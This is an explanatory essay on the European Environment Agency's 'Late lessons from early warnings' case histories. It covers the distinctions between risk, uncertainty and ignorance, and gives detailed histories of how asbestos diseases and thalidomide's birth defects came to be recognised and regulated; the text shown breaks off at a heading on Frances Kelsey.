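# Unforeseen harms from technology: the "Late lessons from early warnings" cases and what they imply for AI

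## The two reports and what they mean by ignorance

Useful technologies have sometimes caused serious harm that their makers did not intend and, in a few cases, nobody had imagined. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), stable gases that replaced more dangerous ones in refrigerators, thinned the ozone layer, which shields the Earth's surface from ultraviolet light. Asbestos, a mineral fibre that does not burn, gave people a rare cancer decades after they breathed its dust. For any such harm, we can ask whether anyone could have known in time, or whether people knew and carried on. This question matters for every technology that spreads faster than people gain experience with it, including artificial intelligence (AI).

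The European Environment Agency (EEA), which supplies environmental information to the European Union and its member states, has published two collections of case histories on unforeseen harms from technology. The first, *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), contains 14 case histories. David Gee, an agency staff member who had worked for trade unions and environmental groups, initiated it, and Poul Harremoës, an environmental engineer at the Technical University of Denmark, chaired the editorial team. Gee also originated the second collection, *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013). According to PreventionWeb's *The cost of ignoring the warning signs*, which carries the agency's announcement, the 2013 volume has 750 pages and 20 new case studies, bringing the total to 34. Researchers still use the approach. Foss Hansen and colleagues applied it in 2024 to PFAS, a large group of very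 long-lived fluorinated chemicals, as *Boundaries, Limits, Global Threats* recounts.

For the 2001 volume the editors put the same four questions to every author:

- When did the first credible scientific warning of harm appear?
- What did regulators and others do, or fail to do, to reduce the risk, and when?
- What costs and benefits followed, and on whom did they fall?
- What lessons could help future decisions?

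The authors had the most trouble with the question about costs and benefits. Most of them were technical experts, not economists, and the editors doubted that a single figure could credibly sum up gains and losses that fall on different people.

The European Environment Agency looked for authors who had already studied their case at length, and many had taken part in it. Joe Farman, who wrote the chapter on CFCs, had discovered the ozone hole. Morris Greenberg, co-author of the chapter on asbestos, had helped to set up the first register of asbestos cancers. The editors told readers about this involvement. Such authors know the cases first-hand, but they also have a stake in concluding that somebody should have listened sooner. How the editors chose the cases is disputed separately. The 2001 volume covers only hazards that are now understood well enough to judge how governments dealt with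 them. The 2013 volume covers both long-settled poisonings and questions that were still open when it appeared, such as whether mobile phones cause brain tumours.

Seven of the eight cases examined below have a chapter in one volume or the other.

| Case | What it is | EEA chapter |
|---|---|---|
| Asbestos | Fireproof mineral fibre | 2001, by David Gee and Morris Greenberg |
| PCBs (polychlorinated biphenyls) | Industrial oils for electrical equipment | 2001, by Janna Koppe and Jane Keys |
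| CFCs | Refrigerants and aerosol propellants | 2001, by Joe Farman |
| DES (diethylstilboestrol) | Synthetic oestrogen that doctors gave to pregnant women | 2001, by Dolores Ibarreta and Shanna Swan |
| TBT (tributyltin) | Ingredient of paints that keep ships' hulls free of growth | 2001, by David Santillo, Paul Johnston and William Langston |
| BSE (bovine spongiform encephalopathy) | Fatal brain disease of cattle, or "mad cow disease" | 2001, by Patrick van Zwanenberg and Erik Millstone |
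| DDT | Insecticide | 2013, by Henk Bouwman and three colleagues |
| Thalidomide | Sedative | None |

Neither volume has a chapter on thalidomide, though people often mention it alongside the cases in the reports. The 2001 volume listed it, with lead and the drying of the Aral Sea, among the disasters it had not examined. The 2013 volume added a chapter on lead in petrol. Thalidomide is relevant here because it can be compared with DES, another drug taken by pregnant women. Thalidomide's injuries were visible at birth, while those of DES appeared when the children had grown up. Together the two cases show how much the speed of recognising a harm depends on latency, the time between first exposure and the appearance of the harm.

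### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

The vocabulary is set out in *Twelve late lessons*, the chapter of the European Environment Agency's 2001 report in which the editors drew their conclusions for policy. They took it from an earlier European project on technological risk, in which one of them, Andy Stirling, had taken part, rather than deriving it from the cases. The case histories were a chance to try it out.

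In this vocabulary, people face risk when they know all the possible outcomes in advance and can give each a probability. An insurer setting premiums for house fires works under risk. Under uncertainty, people know the possible outcomes but lack an adequate basis for the probabilities, perhaps because the activity is new or its setting is complex. The agency's example is the use of antibiotics in animal feed from 1969, when the Swann Committee, a British expert group, called for restrictions. Regulators then knew that the practice might breed resistant bacteria that infect people, but they could not say how likely that was.

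Ignorance means that some of the possible outcomes are unknown, so nobody can give them a probability. The European Environment Agency gives two examples. One is the damage that CFCs do to the ozone layer, before scientists first proposed a mechanism for it in 1974. The other is mesothelioma, the rare cancer that asbestos causes in the lining of the chest and abdomen, before 1959. Each was an unconceived effect, meaning one that nobody had stated as a possibility when the technology came into use.

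In *More or less precaution?*, a chapter of the European Environment Agency's 2013 volume, Gee argues that ignorance is different from even very great uncertainty, because one has to be uncertain about something. An analyst who faces uncertainty can work through scenarios or add a safety margin, but under ignorance the scenario that matters is missing from the list. In 1930, one would naturally have asked whether CFCs, as refrigerants, burn or poison people. A longer and more careful study of that question would have answered it better, but would not have revealed that CFCs damage the ozone layer. Gee says that more research does help, but that it also turns up new uncertainties and new areas of ignorance.

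The distinction has moral consequences too. Van de Poel (2015), in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, observes that doctors running a clinical trial usually know which effects are possible, even where they lack reliable probabilities, so they can tell patients what they are agreeing to. Some effects of a new technology may be unknown, and then nobody has the information that informed consent would require. He therefore treats the introduction of a technology as an experiment on society, an idea the 2001 editors had also taken from the sociologists Wolfgang Krohn and Johannes Weyer. Van de Poel connects it with a dilemma David Collingridge described, in which people do not know a technology's effects while it is young and easy to change, and by the time they do, it is often too entrenched to change.

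"Known risk" and "ignorance" describe what people knew about a particular harm, not about a substance as a whole. In the European Environment Agency's 2001 table, the editors dated asbestos as a known risk from 1965, but in the 2013 table Gee dated it from 1930. They probably had different diseases in mind. The 2001 entry covers respiratory disease, lung cancer and mesothelioma together. Gee's entry names no disease, but 1930 fits asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs that the agency elsewhere describes as identified between 1906 and 1929. So in 1950, the same factory workers faced a known risk of asbestosis and a risk of mesothelioma that was still a case of ignorance.

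The most useful of the other categories in Gee's table is indeterminacy, by which he means that people put technologies to uses nobody predicted. His example is the X-ray machine in children's shoe shops in the 1950s.

### Who does not know

"Nobody knew" can mean that no official knew, or that nobody anywhere did. The 2001 editors use "institutional ignorance" for cases where the relevant knowledge exists somewhere in society but has not reached the people making the decisions. Societal ignorance means that nobody has the knowledge. Benzene, an industrial solvent, is an example of institutional ignorance, though not one of the eight cases. Evidence that it harmed people was accumulating from the 19th century, but nobody collated it.

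The editors find institutional ignorance in most of their cases and societal ignorance in many. Better communication can cure institutional ignorance, because someone already has the knowledge and can pass it on. For societal ignorance, which communication can't cure, the editors recommend scientific research and a greater variety of technologies, so that an unforeseen problem with one of them does less damage. Which kind of ignorance a case involves depends on whose knowledge counts. If the workers in a plant have noticed that their colleagues fall ill and no doctor has, the ignorance is institutional by the editors' definition, though a historian who reads only medical journals would take it for societal.

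Under the precautionary principle, which gave the 2001 volume its subtitle, action against a possible serious harm need not wait for scientific certainty. German scientists and policymakers developed the principle in the 1970s in response to dying forests. Its best-known wording is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration of 1992, in which governments agreed that a lack of full certainty does not excuse delaying cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. That wording covers threats that someone has already named, so it fits uncertainty better than ignorance. Gee's working definition of 2013 explicitly mentions ignorance. Yet he also holds that every responsible use of the principle needs some plausible evidence linking an exposure to a harm, and no such evidence can exist for an effect that nobody has thought of. The agency addresses this difficulty by looking at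 properties that would make any surprise worse, such as persistence, meaning that a substance breaks down very slowly in the environment, and bioaccumulation, meaning that it builds up in an organism faster than the organism can remove it.

### Four dates for each case

To tell ignorance from neglect one needs dates, and the EEA's questions ask for only some of them. They do not ask when the technology came into wide use. And "the first credible warning" can run together two events that may lie years apart: somebody suggests that an effect might happen, and somebody shows that it does. A fuller test gives each case four dates:

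1. the first wide use of the technology;
2. the first statement, by anyone, of the decisive effect as a possibility;
3. the first good evidence that the effect occurs;
4. the first effective action against it.

Society is ignorant of an effect from the time the technology comes into wide use until someone first describes the effect. Society is then roughly in a state of uncertainty until good evidence arrives. If years pass between good evidence and effective action, that delay is neglect, whatever the reasons for it, because people already knew enough to act.

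The history of mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, includes both ignorance and neglect. Asbestos came into use around the 1850s. The agency dates the end of ignorance about this cancer to 1959 and its identification to 1960, and the British government decided to ban white asbestos in 1998. About a century of ignorance was therefore followed by almost forty years of neglect. Both figures are rough, because industry used little asbestos in the 1850s and some partial controls came before the ban. For asbestosis, another disease caused by asbestos, the period of ignorance was much shorter, because Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported in 1898 that the dust had injured people who worked in it. The period of neglect was much longer if only the ban counts as effective action.

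Hocherman, Trop and Ghermandi (2025), in *Time lags in environmental governance*, divide delays in a similar way. Drawing on a review of 101 publications, they separate the lag between a human pressure on nature and its visible impact from the lag between that impact and the policy response. They therefore measure society's delay in responding from when the damage becomes visible. For CFCs, that would be too late, because scientists had proposed that CFCs damage the ozone layer in 1974, eleven years before the ozone hole was discovered.

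Two of the four dates are open to argument. The date of the first statement is only the earliest that anyone has found, and a forgotten paper could move it back. In his 2001 preface, Domingo Jiménez Beltrán, then the agency's director, allowed that people might have missed important clues about CFCs before 1974. To count, a statement has to name the effect. If a vague remark that new chemicals could be dangerous were enough, no effect would ever qualify as unconceived. The date of good evidence depends on how much proof one asks for. Since 1973, Swedish chemicals law has let regulators act on a scientific suspicion of risk, while a criminal court requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. A historian who applies the Swedish standard will find more years of neglect in the same record than one who applies the court's.

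The European Environment Agency found both ignorance and neglect in its case studies. Its 2001 conclusions begin by saying that inaction in many cases led to costs that people had not foreseen, and sometimes could not have foreseen, and that decision-makers in many cases plainly ignored the warnings they had. By 2013 the emphasis had moved towards neglect. The agency introduced most of the cases in both volumes as ones where warnings existed but no preventive action followed, and in the 2013 chapters on health hazards, including DDT, it found more than enough evidence for much earlier action.

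## Asbestos, 1898–1965: a known lung disease and an unexpected cancer

Asbestos has the longest record of warnings of the eight cases. *Asbestos*, Gee and Greenberg's chapter in the 2001 volume, reports that companies began mining it on an industrial scale at Thetford, Canada, in 1879, and that within twenty years manufacturers had developed more than 100 products from it. Doctors had firm evidence of asbestosis, the scarring of the lungs, by 1930, of lung cancer by 1955 and of mesothelioma only after 1960. The order matters because regulators built their rules around asbestosis and kept using it to judge whether asbestos was safe.

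### Asbestosis, 1898–1931

Lucy Deane's 1898 report listed asbestos work among four dusty trades that were visibly injuring people. A medical inspector had found sharp, glass-like particles in the dust under a microscope. In 1906 a French inspector reported some 50 deaths among women in asbestos textile work, and in 1909 and 1910 two other women inspectors made observations similar to Deane's. Nobody refuted these reports, but according to Gee and Greenberg, officials ignored them.

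In 1906, Montague Murray, a London hospital doctor, told a British government inquiry into industrial diseases about an asbestos worker who had reported his workmates' deaths. Murray added that factories were now taking considerable trouble over dust, so lung disease was less likely than before. The inquiry left asbestos disease off its list. By 1918, American and Canadian insurers were declining to cover asbestos workers.

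Part of the delay came from doctors' focus on free crystalline silica, the dust of quartz and sandstone, which they knew scars the lungs. Merewether and Price (1930) explain in *Report on Effects of Asbestos Dust on the Lungs and Dust Suppression* that the silica in asbestos is chemically bound to metals such as magnesium and iron, and that few people had studied dusts of that kind. *Too little too late*, Bartrip's history of the first British regulations, also attributes the delay to factory inspectors' earlier push for better ventilation, which must have reduced the number of cases anyone could notice.

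In 1928 a doctor found severe scarring in the lungs of an asbestos worker who had no tuberculosis and no exposure to other harmful dusts. The Factory Department asked E. R. A. Merewether, a medical inspector, and C. W. Price, an engineering inspector, to find out whether his case was an exception. They estimated that about 2,200 people in Britain worked in nearly pure asbestos dust, and they examined 363 of them. Because few had stayed in the trade for long, they picked the longest-serving workers in each factory. They also recorded each person's earlier jobs and illnesses to rule out other causes.

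About a quarter of the 363 workers had asbestosis. Gee and Greenberg report that the share was 66% among those employed for 20 years or more and zero among those employed for less than four. The 66% figure is based on only 21 workers. It is probably too low, because with one exception Merewether and Price examined only people who were at work that day, and those whom the disease had already disabled were at home. Merewether and Price also explained why workers noticed the disease so late. Scar tissue grows slowly between the air cells, but the lungs have a lot of spare capacity, so a worker feels short of breath only when the scarring has used it up.

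Within a year, Parliament introduced the 1931 asbestos regulations, the first anywhere to require dust control, medical checks and compensation. They covered only parts of the manufacturing process, and inspectors brought just two prosecutions under them between 1931 and 1968.

Two features of the 1930 inquiry had lasting consequences. It excluded everyone who worked in mixed dusts, which was sensible because nobody could interpret the effects of mixed dusts until the effect of pure asbestos was clear. It also described a workforce that was very new to the trade. In several factories, 683 of the 775 workers on the relevant processes had been in the industry for less than ten years, so a disease that takes 30 or 40 years to appear was very unlikely to be found among them.

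### Lung cancer, 1932–1955

The first hints of cancer came from people who already had asbestosis. In 1932 Ronald Tage, a freelance investigator, told Britain's Trades Union Congress about three asbestosis cases with cancer at one London factory, and American and British doctors published similar cases from 1935. *Asbestos, Smoking and Lung Cancer* (Klebe, Leigh and colleagues, 2019) describes how the German researchers Nordmann and Sorge estimated in 1938 that about 12% of asbestosis patients might develop lung cancer, and then produced lung tumours in mice that inhaled asbestos. In 1943 the German government entitled workers with both asbestosis and lung cancer to compensation. In Britain, Merewether reported in 1949 that pathologists had found lung cancer in 31 of 235 people (13%) who had died with asbestosis, but in only 91 of 6,884 (1.3%) who had died with silicosis, a similar scarring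 caused by free silica.

Autopsy figures like these can mislead, because pathologists tend to examine unusual deaths. A better test is to follow a defined group of workers and compare their deaths with those of the general population. Turner Brothers, an asbestos company in Rochdale, asked the epidemiologist Richard Doll to do this in 1953. He traced 113 men who had worked for at least 20 years in dusty parts of the factory. Eleven had died of lung cancer, compared with the 0.8 expected from national rates, and Doll estimated the average risk at about ten times normal. The company's directors tried to stop him from publishing, but his paper appeared in 1955. Britain began compensating workers for asbestos-related lung cancer 30 years later, but only if they also had asbestosis.

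All eleven of Doll's cancer patients also had asbestosis, so it was natural to think of the cancer as a complication of the lung scarring, and to expect that dust levels low enough to prevent asbestosis would also prevent the cancer. Klebe and colleagues now judge that asbestos can cause lung cancer without asbestosis, though some specialists still disagree.

### Mesothelioma, 1956–1965

The unexpected cancer was mesothelioma. In early 1956 C. A. Sleggs, a doctor in Kimberley, South Africa, was treating six patients with a gross thickening of the pleura, the lining around the lungs. Biopsies from two showed mesothelioma, which pathologists elsewhere in the country almost never saw. A laboratory in Johannesburg had examined 10,000 lungs over five years without finding a case outside the series.

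Wagner, Sleggs and Marchand (1960), in *Diffuse Pleural Mesothelioma and Asbestos Exposure in the North Western Cape Province*, had two reasons to suspect asbestos as the cause. The first patient they examined after death had asbestos in his lungs, and ten patients came from a hospital that took suspected tuberculosis cases from a large asbestos mining area. But the patients included housewives, cattle herders, farmers, an insurance agent and an accountant, and none was working in the mines, which seemed to rule asbestos out. The link emerged only when the doctors asked about the patients' childhoods. The accountant had left the mining town of Kuruman at age seven and died in 1957, in his mid-thirties. Other patients had played on the mine dumps or gone to school near the sheds where women and children hammered fibre out of the rock.

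Sources give two counts of these cases, and both are correct. The body of the 1960 paper describes 33 patients, all but one with a probable exposure to crocidolite, or blue asbestos. An addendum raises the total to 47 by the end of June 1960, 45 of them with a possible exposure. Gee and Greenberg use the later figure.

The paper had no comparison group, which was a weakness. In a district full of asbestos mines, many healthy people would also have been exposed, and something else in the area might have been causing the tumours. Wagner and colleagues could partly answer the second point. Four of their patients had apparently never lived in the district but had handled asbestos elsewhere, three of them lagging boilers or steam pipes and one making fireproof clothing.

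Newhouse and Thompson (1965) provided a comparison group in *Epidemiology of Mesothelial Tumors in the London Area*. They started from 83 confirmed cases in the files of the London Hospital, the earliest from a patient who had died in 1917. They traced the histories of 76 and matched each with another hospital patient of the same sex and similar age. Forty of the 76 had worked with asbestos or lived with someone who did, compared with nine of the 76 controls, so the odds of exposure were about eight times higher among the cancer patients. The cancer patients' histories came mostly from relatives' memories, while the controls could describe their own. If anything, this would have led Newhouse and Thompson to miss exposures among the cancer patients and understate the difference.

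Nine of the 40 had never worked with asbestos themselves. Most were wives who had washed or brushed down their husbands' work clothes, and two were men who, as boys, had sisters working in an asbestos factory. Of the 36 patients with no exposure at work or at home, 11 had lived within half a mile of the factory, compared with 5 of 67 controls. The shortest exposure in the series was five weeks.

In New York, Selikoff, Churg and Hammond followed 632 building insulation workers, whose exposure was fairly light and intermittent (*Asbestos Exposure and Neoplasia*, 1964). Forty-five had died of cancer of the lung or pleura, compared with 6.6 expected, and four of the 255 deaths from all causes were from mesothelioma. A manufacturer had refused Selikoff access to its records, so he turned to trade union files and studied people who used asbestos instead of people who made it. According to Gee and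 Greenberg, most experts accepted by 1964 that asbestos causes mesothelioma.

### Why a few months of dust can be enough

Inhaled asbestos fibres can travel from the lungs into the pleural space. Fluid drains from that space through pores about 10 micrometres wide, where long fibres get stuck (Jaurand, Murphy and Felley-Bosco, 2025, *Asbestos and disease genomics*). These fibres are too long for scavenger cells called macrophages to swallow, and the cells' failed attempts keep the tissue inflamed. Over decades, the inflammation exposes the cells lining the pleural space to reactive forms of oxygen, which can damage their DNA.

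In laboratory dishes, human cells from the lining die within days of taking up asbestos. A dead cell cannot become a tumour, which counts against the older idea that fibres cause cancer by piercing cells and breaking their chromosomes. *Preventive and therapeutic opportunities* instead proposes that the dying cells matter mainly because they release a protein, HMGB1, that triggers inflammation around them. The mechanism is still unsettled, and *Pleural mesothelioma (PMe)* lists four competing hypotheses.

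On any of these accounts, exposure continues after the worker leaves the factory. *Pleural mesothelioma and lung cancer risks in relation to occupational history* gives estimates of roughly 6 to 10 years for the lungs to clear half of their crocidolite fibres, and perhaps 20 years for amosite, or brown asbestos. With a half-life of 20 years, a quarter of the fibres inhaled during one summer job are still in the lungs 40 years later.

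Peto, Seidman and Selikoff (1982), in *Mesothelioma mortality in asbestos workers*, worked out how the danger grows with time. They used deaths between 1967 and 1979 among 17,800 members of a North American insulation workers' union, 236 of them from mesothelioma before the age of 80. The pattern fitted a simple formula:

annual death rate = *b* × *t*^*k*

Here *t* is the number of years since first exposure, *b* depends on the amount and type of asbestos, and *k* sets how steeply the rate climbs. For men who started work between 1922 and 1946, the best fit was *k* = 3.2 and *b* = 4.37 × 10⁻⁸. Peto and colleagues advised taking *k* as "between 3 and 4". With *k* = 3.2, the rate at 40 years is 4^3.2, or about 84, times the rate at 10 years. The last column below gives the cumulative deaths the formula implies among 1,000 such workers, ignoring other causes of death.

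| Years since first exposure | Deaths per 1,000 workers in that year | Multiple of the rate at 10 years | Total deaths per 1,000 workers so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.07 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 20 | 0.64 | 9 | 3 |
| 30 | 2.3 | 34 | 17 |
| 40 | 5.8 | 84 | 56 |

The early figures are, if anything, too high. Peto and colleagues noticed that the formula overstated deaths in the first 15 years. They found that a different formula, in which the rate rises with the square of time after a ten-year delay, fitted those years better. It gives no deaths in the first decade. The two formulas nearly agree afterwards, since both make the rate at 40 years about nine times the rate at 20. For the longest follow-up times, *Software for Apportionment of Asbestos-Related Mesotheliomas* cites a study that followed workers for 50 years and found that the rate of pleural mesothelioma levelled off after 40 to 45 years.

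The formula also helps to explain the cases that followed short exposures. Time is measured from the first exposure, whatever the person's age, so people exposed as children have the most years ahead in which the disease can develop. The length of exposure changes *b* but hardly changes the shape of the curve, and for exposures of up to ten years the risk is roughly proportional to duration. Six months of work would then carry about a twentieth of the risk of ten years' work. For most cancers, an increase of that size would go unnoticed among cases with other causes, but mesothelioma is so rare in people without exposure that even a small group of cases stands out.

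Mesotheliomas become noticeable only decades after exposure. The crocidolite mine at Wittenoom in Western Australia had one known case in 1960 and a second in 1969. *Malignant mesotheliomas in former miners and millers of crocidolite at Wittenoom* reports 316 cases among the men alone by the end of 2008, diagnosed on average 35 years after they started work there. A study's power, its chance of detecting a real effect, therefore depends on how long it follows people as well as how many it includes. If Doll's 113 men had faced the insulation workers' risk, the formula predicts only one or two mesotheliomas among them between their 20th and 30th years after first exposure.

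### How the known diseases hid the unknown one

Officials set dust limits to prevent asbestosis. In the United States, the Public Health Service proposed a limit in 1938, after a study in which most workers had been employed for less than five years and only 12% for more than ten. Its researchers called the limit tentative, but it remained the standard recommendation for some 30 years (Lemen and Landrigan, 2017, *Toward an Asbestos Ban in the United States*). Britain's 1969 limit also did not account for cancer, although evidence for both cancers had been published by then. Julian Peto later told a government inquiry that one worker in ten would get asbestosis even at that level.

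The London cases show what such rules missed. Newhouse and Thompson knew the jobs of 17 patients who had worked at the same large asbestos factory. Seven had done work for which the 1931 regulations required no medical supervision, such as making gas-mask filters, pipe insulation or brake linings. The regulations did not cover the wives and neighbours at all.

Researchers kept studying factories, although, as the epidemiologist David Ozonoff points out, the 1930 report had already named shipbuilding, electrical work and insulation as places to expect a hazard. Factories were easier to study because they had a fixed workforce and a file on each employee, while laggers (insulation workers) moved from ship to ship. Peto has called the concentration on factories a "stupid mistake". When the US Navy did study shipyards during the Second World War, its researchers found three cases of asbestosis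 among the pipe coverers and concluded that the work was safe below the 1938 limit, even though most of the men had been exposed for less than five years.

Improvements in the factories caused a subtler problem, which Gee and Greenberg call the "latency lacuna". When a study finds harm among people who started work 30 years ago, the company can reply, often truthfully, that conditions were much worse then. Murray had used this argument in 1906. To find out whether the new conditions are safe, researchers must wait another 30 years, and by then the factory has probably improved again. At a conference in New York in 1964, J. F. Knox, the Turner Brothers company doctor, and his colleagues suggested that the hazard in the regulated parts of the Rochdale factory might have disappeared completely. But a worker hired in 1933, when the British regulations took effect, was only in the 31st year after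 first exposure. Seven of the patients from the London factory had started work there after the regulations came in. None had started after 1943, but that was weak evidence of safety, because later recruits had had barely twenty years to fall ill. In the meantime, managers and workers could point to healthy pensioners, overlooking those who had not survived.

Russia still mines and processes chrysotile, or white asbestos. *Cause-specific mortality among workers in asbestos mining and enrichment factories* examines workers in that industry. Before 1975, men in the processing factories died of lung cancer more often than the company's other male workers. Among men employed later, the difference disappeared, and the researchers presume better dust control is the reason. They may be right, but the later recruits have also had less time for a difference to show.

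Smoking made it harder to link lung cancer to asbestos. In one study of asbestos workers, asbestos alone raised the risk about fivefold, smoking alone about tenfold, and the two together more than fiftyfold. As smoking spread, lung cancer became common everywhere, and a company could blame cigarettes for any particular death. German doctors could see the link more easily in 1938, when lung cancer was still rare. Smoking does not cause mesothelioma, so once doctors recognised that tumour, its link with asbestos was easier to prove.

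Asbestosis may also have hidden mesothelioma by killing people first. In *A Further Study of the Incidence of Cancer of the Lung*, Kennaway and Kennaway cite official figures for 1939 to 1944 in which people who died of asbestosis had worked with the dust for an average of only 15 years. Many of the most heavily exposed workers of that generation probably died before they could develop mesothelioma, which takes 35 or 40 years to appear. If so, better dust control made the cancer more visible because more workers lived long enough to develop it.

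### Could anyone have foreseen mesothelioma?

Doctors had seen mesothelioma alongside asbestos exposure in the 1940s and 1950s, as Gee and Greenberg themselves say, although the European Environment Agency treats it as a case of ignorance until 1959. Wagner and colleagues list several such reports. By 1955 Doll had counted 61 published cases of lung cancer with asbestosis, one of which was really a mesothelioma. P. Cartier mentioned two mesothelioma cases from a Canadian chrysotile mine during a discussion in 1952, and H. C. M. van der Schoot described three more in 1958. That same year, a German researcher produced tumours in rats by injecting them with asbestos.

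These reports only slightly weaken the claim that nobody could have known, because a doctor who reports two tumours among miners has not necessarily proposed that the mineral caused them. If Cartier's remark does count as the first statement of the effect, ignorance ended in 1952 instead of 1959, after some seventy years of industrial mining, and the years from 1952 to 1960 were a period of uncertainty.

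The reports did not add up to a warning, partly because pathologists disagreed about whether mesothelioma existed. H. E. Robertson had argued in 1924 that cancers of the pleura always spread there from another organ, and some authorities still agreed with him in 1957. A pathologist who held this view and found a mesothelioma in an asbestos worker would have looked for the original tumour elsewhere, most likely in the lung, and counted the patient as another case of lung cancer, which was already well known. Other cases were mistaken for tuberculosis. One of the South African patients was treated for it for six months before a biopsy showed that she had mesothelioma.

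The London Hospital's files are the strongest evidence that people could have discovered the link between asbestos and mesothelioma earlier. They included specimens going back to 1917, but only ten of the 83 patients had died before 1950, which limited the opportunity. Nobody in 1930 could reasonably have predicted that asbestos would cause mesothelioma. By the early 1950s, an investigator who took the tumour seriously and asked patients where they had grown up might have found the link a few years before Wagner and Sleggs did.

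Acting on the known disease would have achieved more than those few years. Gee and Greenberg argue that strict control of asbestosis before anyone discovered the cancers would have reduced their toll, since the same dust causes all three diseases. The formula supports this argument, because breathing less dust lowers *b*. Strict control would not have saved everyone, because even a little exposure can cause mesothelioma.

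### Deaths and bans since 1965

Lemen and Landrigan report that industry representatives at a New York Academy of Sciences conference in the 1960s agreed that only an end to asbestos use would prevent the cancers. Others thought the benefits were too great to give up, and *The Lancet* argued in 1967 that asbestos could save more lives than it could possibly endanger. The main argument for asbestos was that it protected people from fire. A writer in 1919 had claimed that it could have prevented 95% of the 2,216 deaths in theatre fires worldwide in the 1870s and 1880s. By the mid-1990s, British officials estimated that asbestos cancers were killing about 3,000 people a year in Britain. Substitutes had existed for most uses by the 1970s, and many American oil refineries had used mineral wool as insulation since the 1940s.

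France banned asbestos in 1997, a year before Britain, and the European Union required its members to ban it by 2005. Canada, a major producer, challenged the French ban at the World Trade Organization and lost in 2001. A Dutch study estimated that the Netherlands would have 52,600 asbestos victims between 1969 and 2030, and that a ban in 1965 rather than 1993 would have spared about 34,000 of them. The United States still had no general ban in 2017, although regulation and lawsuits had cut its consumption from more than 700,000 tons a year to a few hundred. Its Environmental Protection Agency banned chrysotile, the only type still imported, in 2024.

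In 1999 Peto forecast about 250,000 mesothelioma deaths in Europe over the next 35 years, or about 7,000 a year. That period ends in 2034, so the final count is not yet known. The United States recorded 2,597 mesothelioma deaths in 2015, and *The Multifaceted Roles of Autophagy in Infectious, Obstructive, and Malignant Airway Diseases* cites an estimate of more than 40,000 deaths a year worldwide.

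Totals for all asbestos diseases are much less certain, because nobody can tell from a lung tumour whether asbestos or tobacco caused it. Gee and Greenberg put the European total at 250,000 to 400,000 deaths. *The Precautionary Principle*, Kazan-Allen's review of the 2001 volume, gives 500,000 deaths by 2029 for six countries alone. Lemen and Landrigan attribute only 15–20% of American asbestos deaths to mesothelioma. If the same ratio held in Europe, Peto's forecast would imply more than a million European deaths from all asbestos diseases.

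The world produced about 2 million tonnes of asbestos in 1998 and still used about 1.2 million tonnes in 2021, according to Jaurand and colleagues. If the average delay at Wittenoom holds, people who first breathed asbestos dust in 2021 and develop mesothelioma will typically be diagnosed in the 2050s.

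## Thalidomide, 1957–1962: a sedative that injured the unborn

Thalidomide's injuries were visible at birth, about eight months after a pregnant woman took the drug, whereas mesothelioma takes decades to appear. Doctors found the cause within about four years of the launch, but by then the drug had injured thousands of children.

The West German company Chemie Grünenthal came across thalidomide while looking for an antibiotic. *Unlocking a dark past* (Rodríguez-Pérez and Rape, 2018) reports that the drug did nothing to bacteria but put about 60% of patients to sleep. Barbiturates, the usual sedatives of the time, could kill anyone who took too many. In 1956 Grünenthal's researchers reported that mice survived more than 5,000 mg of thalidomide per kilogram of body weight, whereas 300 mg per kilogram of the barbiturate phenobarbitone killed half of them.

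Thalidomide dissolves poorly in water, and the researchers never measured how much reached the animals' blood. Botting, in *The History of Thalidomide* (first published in 2002), thinks the mice survived because they absorbed so little. George Somers, chief pharmacologist at the British licensee, Distillers, suggested the same explanation in print in 1960. Some months after his first experiments, he gave mice finely ground thalidomide in a sugar solution, like the syrup Grünenthal was selling for children, and found it highly toxic.

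Grünenthal launched thalidomide as Contergan in October 1957 (Botting gives November) and sold it without a prescription. Companies marketed it in 46 countries, and by 1960 West Germans were taking a million doses a day, according to UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe*. The drug also relieved nausea, so doctors gave it to women with morning sickness.

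The first complaints about Contergan concerned nerve damage. In October 1959 a neurologist named Voss asked Grünenthal whether the drug might have caused it in three patients who had taken it for a year. The company replied that it had heard of no such effect, although doctors and pharmacists had been telling its representatives about cold and tingling hands and feet since April. By the end of May 1961 there were at least 1,300 cases of nerve damage, and Grünenthal had to make the drug prescription-only.

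### How doctors found the cause

The first child known to have been injured was born in December 1956, before the launch. Her father worked for Grünenthal and had brought free samples home to his wife.

The most striking injury was phocomelia, in which the long bones of an arm or leg are missing or very short, so that the hand or foot grows close to the body. A Munich gynaecologist who saw a case in 1959 found no other in the German literature or in the records of a Bavarian institution for disabled children that went back to 1913. By August 1961 Widukind Lenz, a Hamburg paediatrician, estimated that severe defects of the long bones had become ten times as common in his city.

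Doctors considered infections, radiation, contraceptives and attempted abortions as possible causes of the birth defects. Mothers could not reliably report whether they had taken thalidomide, because some remedies contained it without naming it. In August 1961 a paediatrician named Weicker found Contergan, a brand of thalidomide, in five of his 20 case histories. He stopped suspecting the drug because somebody had wrongly told him that Americans used thalidomide widely and had no such births.

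In Sydney, the obstetrician William McBride suspected thalidomide after only three cases. He delivered the first on 4 May 1961, at a hospital with 4,000 births a year where he had never seen phocomelia before, and the third on 8 June. Thalidomide was the only drug that appeared in all three mothers' notes. On 13 June he persuaded the hospital to stop using it. He also told Distillers' Australian staff, but the company's London office did not receive his report until 21 November.

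By then Lenz had reached the same conclusion. After he met two more mothers who had taken Contergan, he told Weicker, who rechecked his records and found 34 who had also taken it. Lenz wrote to Grünenthal on 16 November, and before the end of the month the companies withdrew the drug in West Germany and Britain. McBride's letter appeared in *The Lancet* on 16 December. He reported multiple severe malformations in almost 20% of babies whose mothers had taken thalidomide in pregnancy, compared with a rate of about 1.5% for congenital abnormalities of any kind among all babies.

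Josef Warkany, a leading expert on birth defects, still had doubts in April 1962 about whether thalidomide caused them. Some mothers who had taken the drug had healthy children, and some who said they had not taken it had injured ones. He became convinced because the epidemic ended after the drug was withdrawn.

Nobody knows exactly how many children thalidomide injured. *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis* (Vargesson, 2015) puts the number at over 10,000, and Medical News Today mentions estimates of up to 20,000. About 5,000 of the children were West German, according to *The Duogynon controversy and ignorance production in post-thalidomide West Germany*. Up to 40% of severely affected babies died in infancy, according to Vargesson. These totals exclude the unknown number who died before birth.

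### Frances Kelsey's refusal

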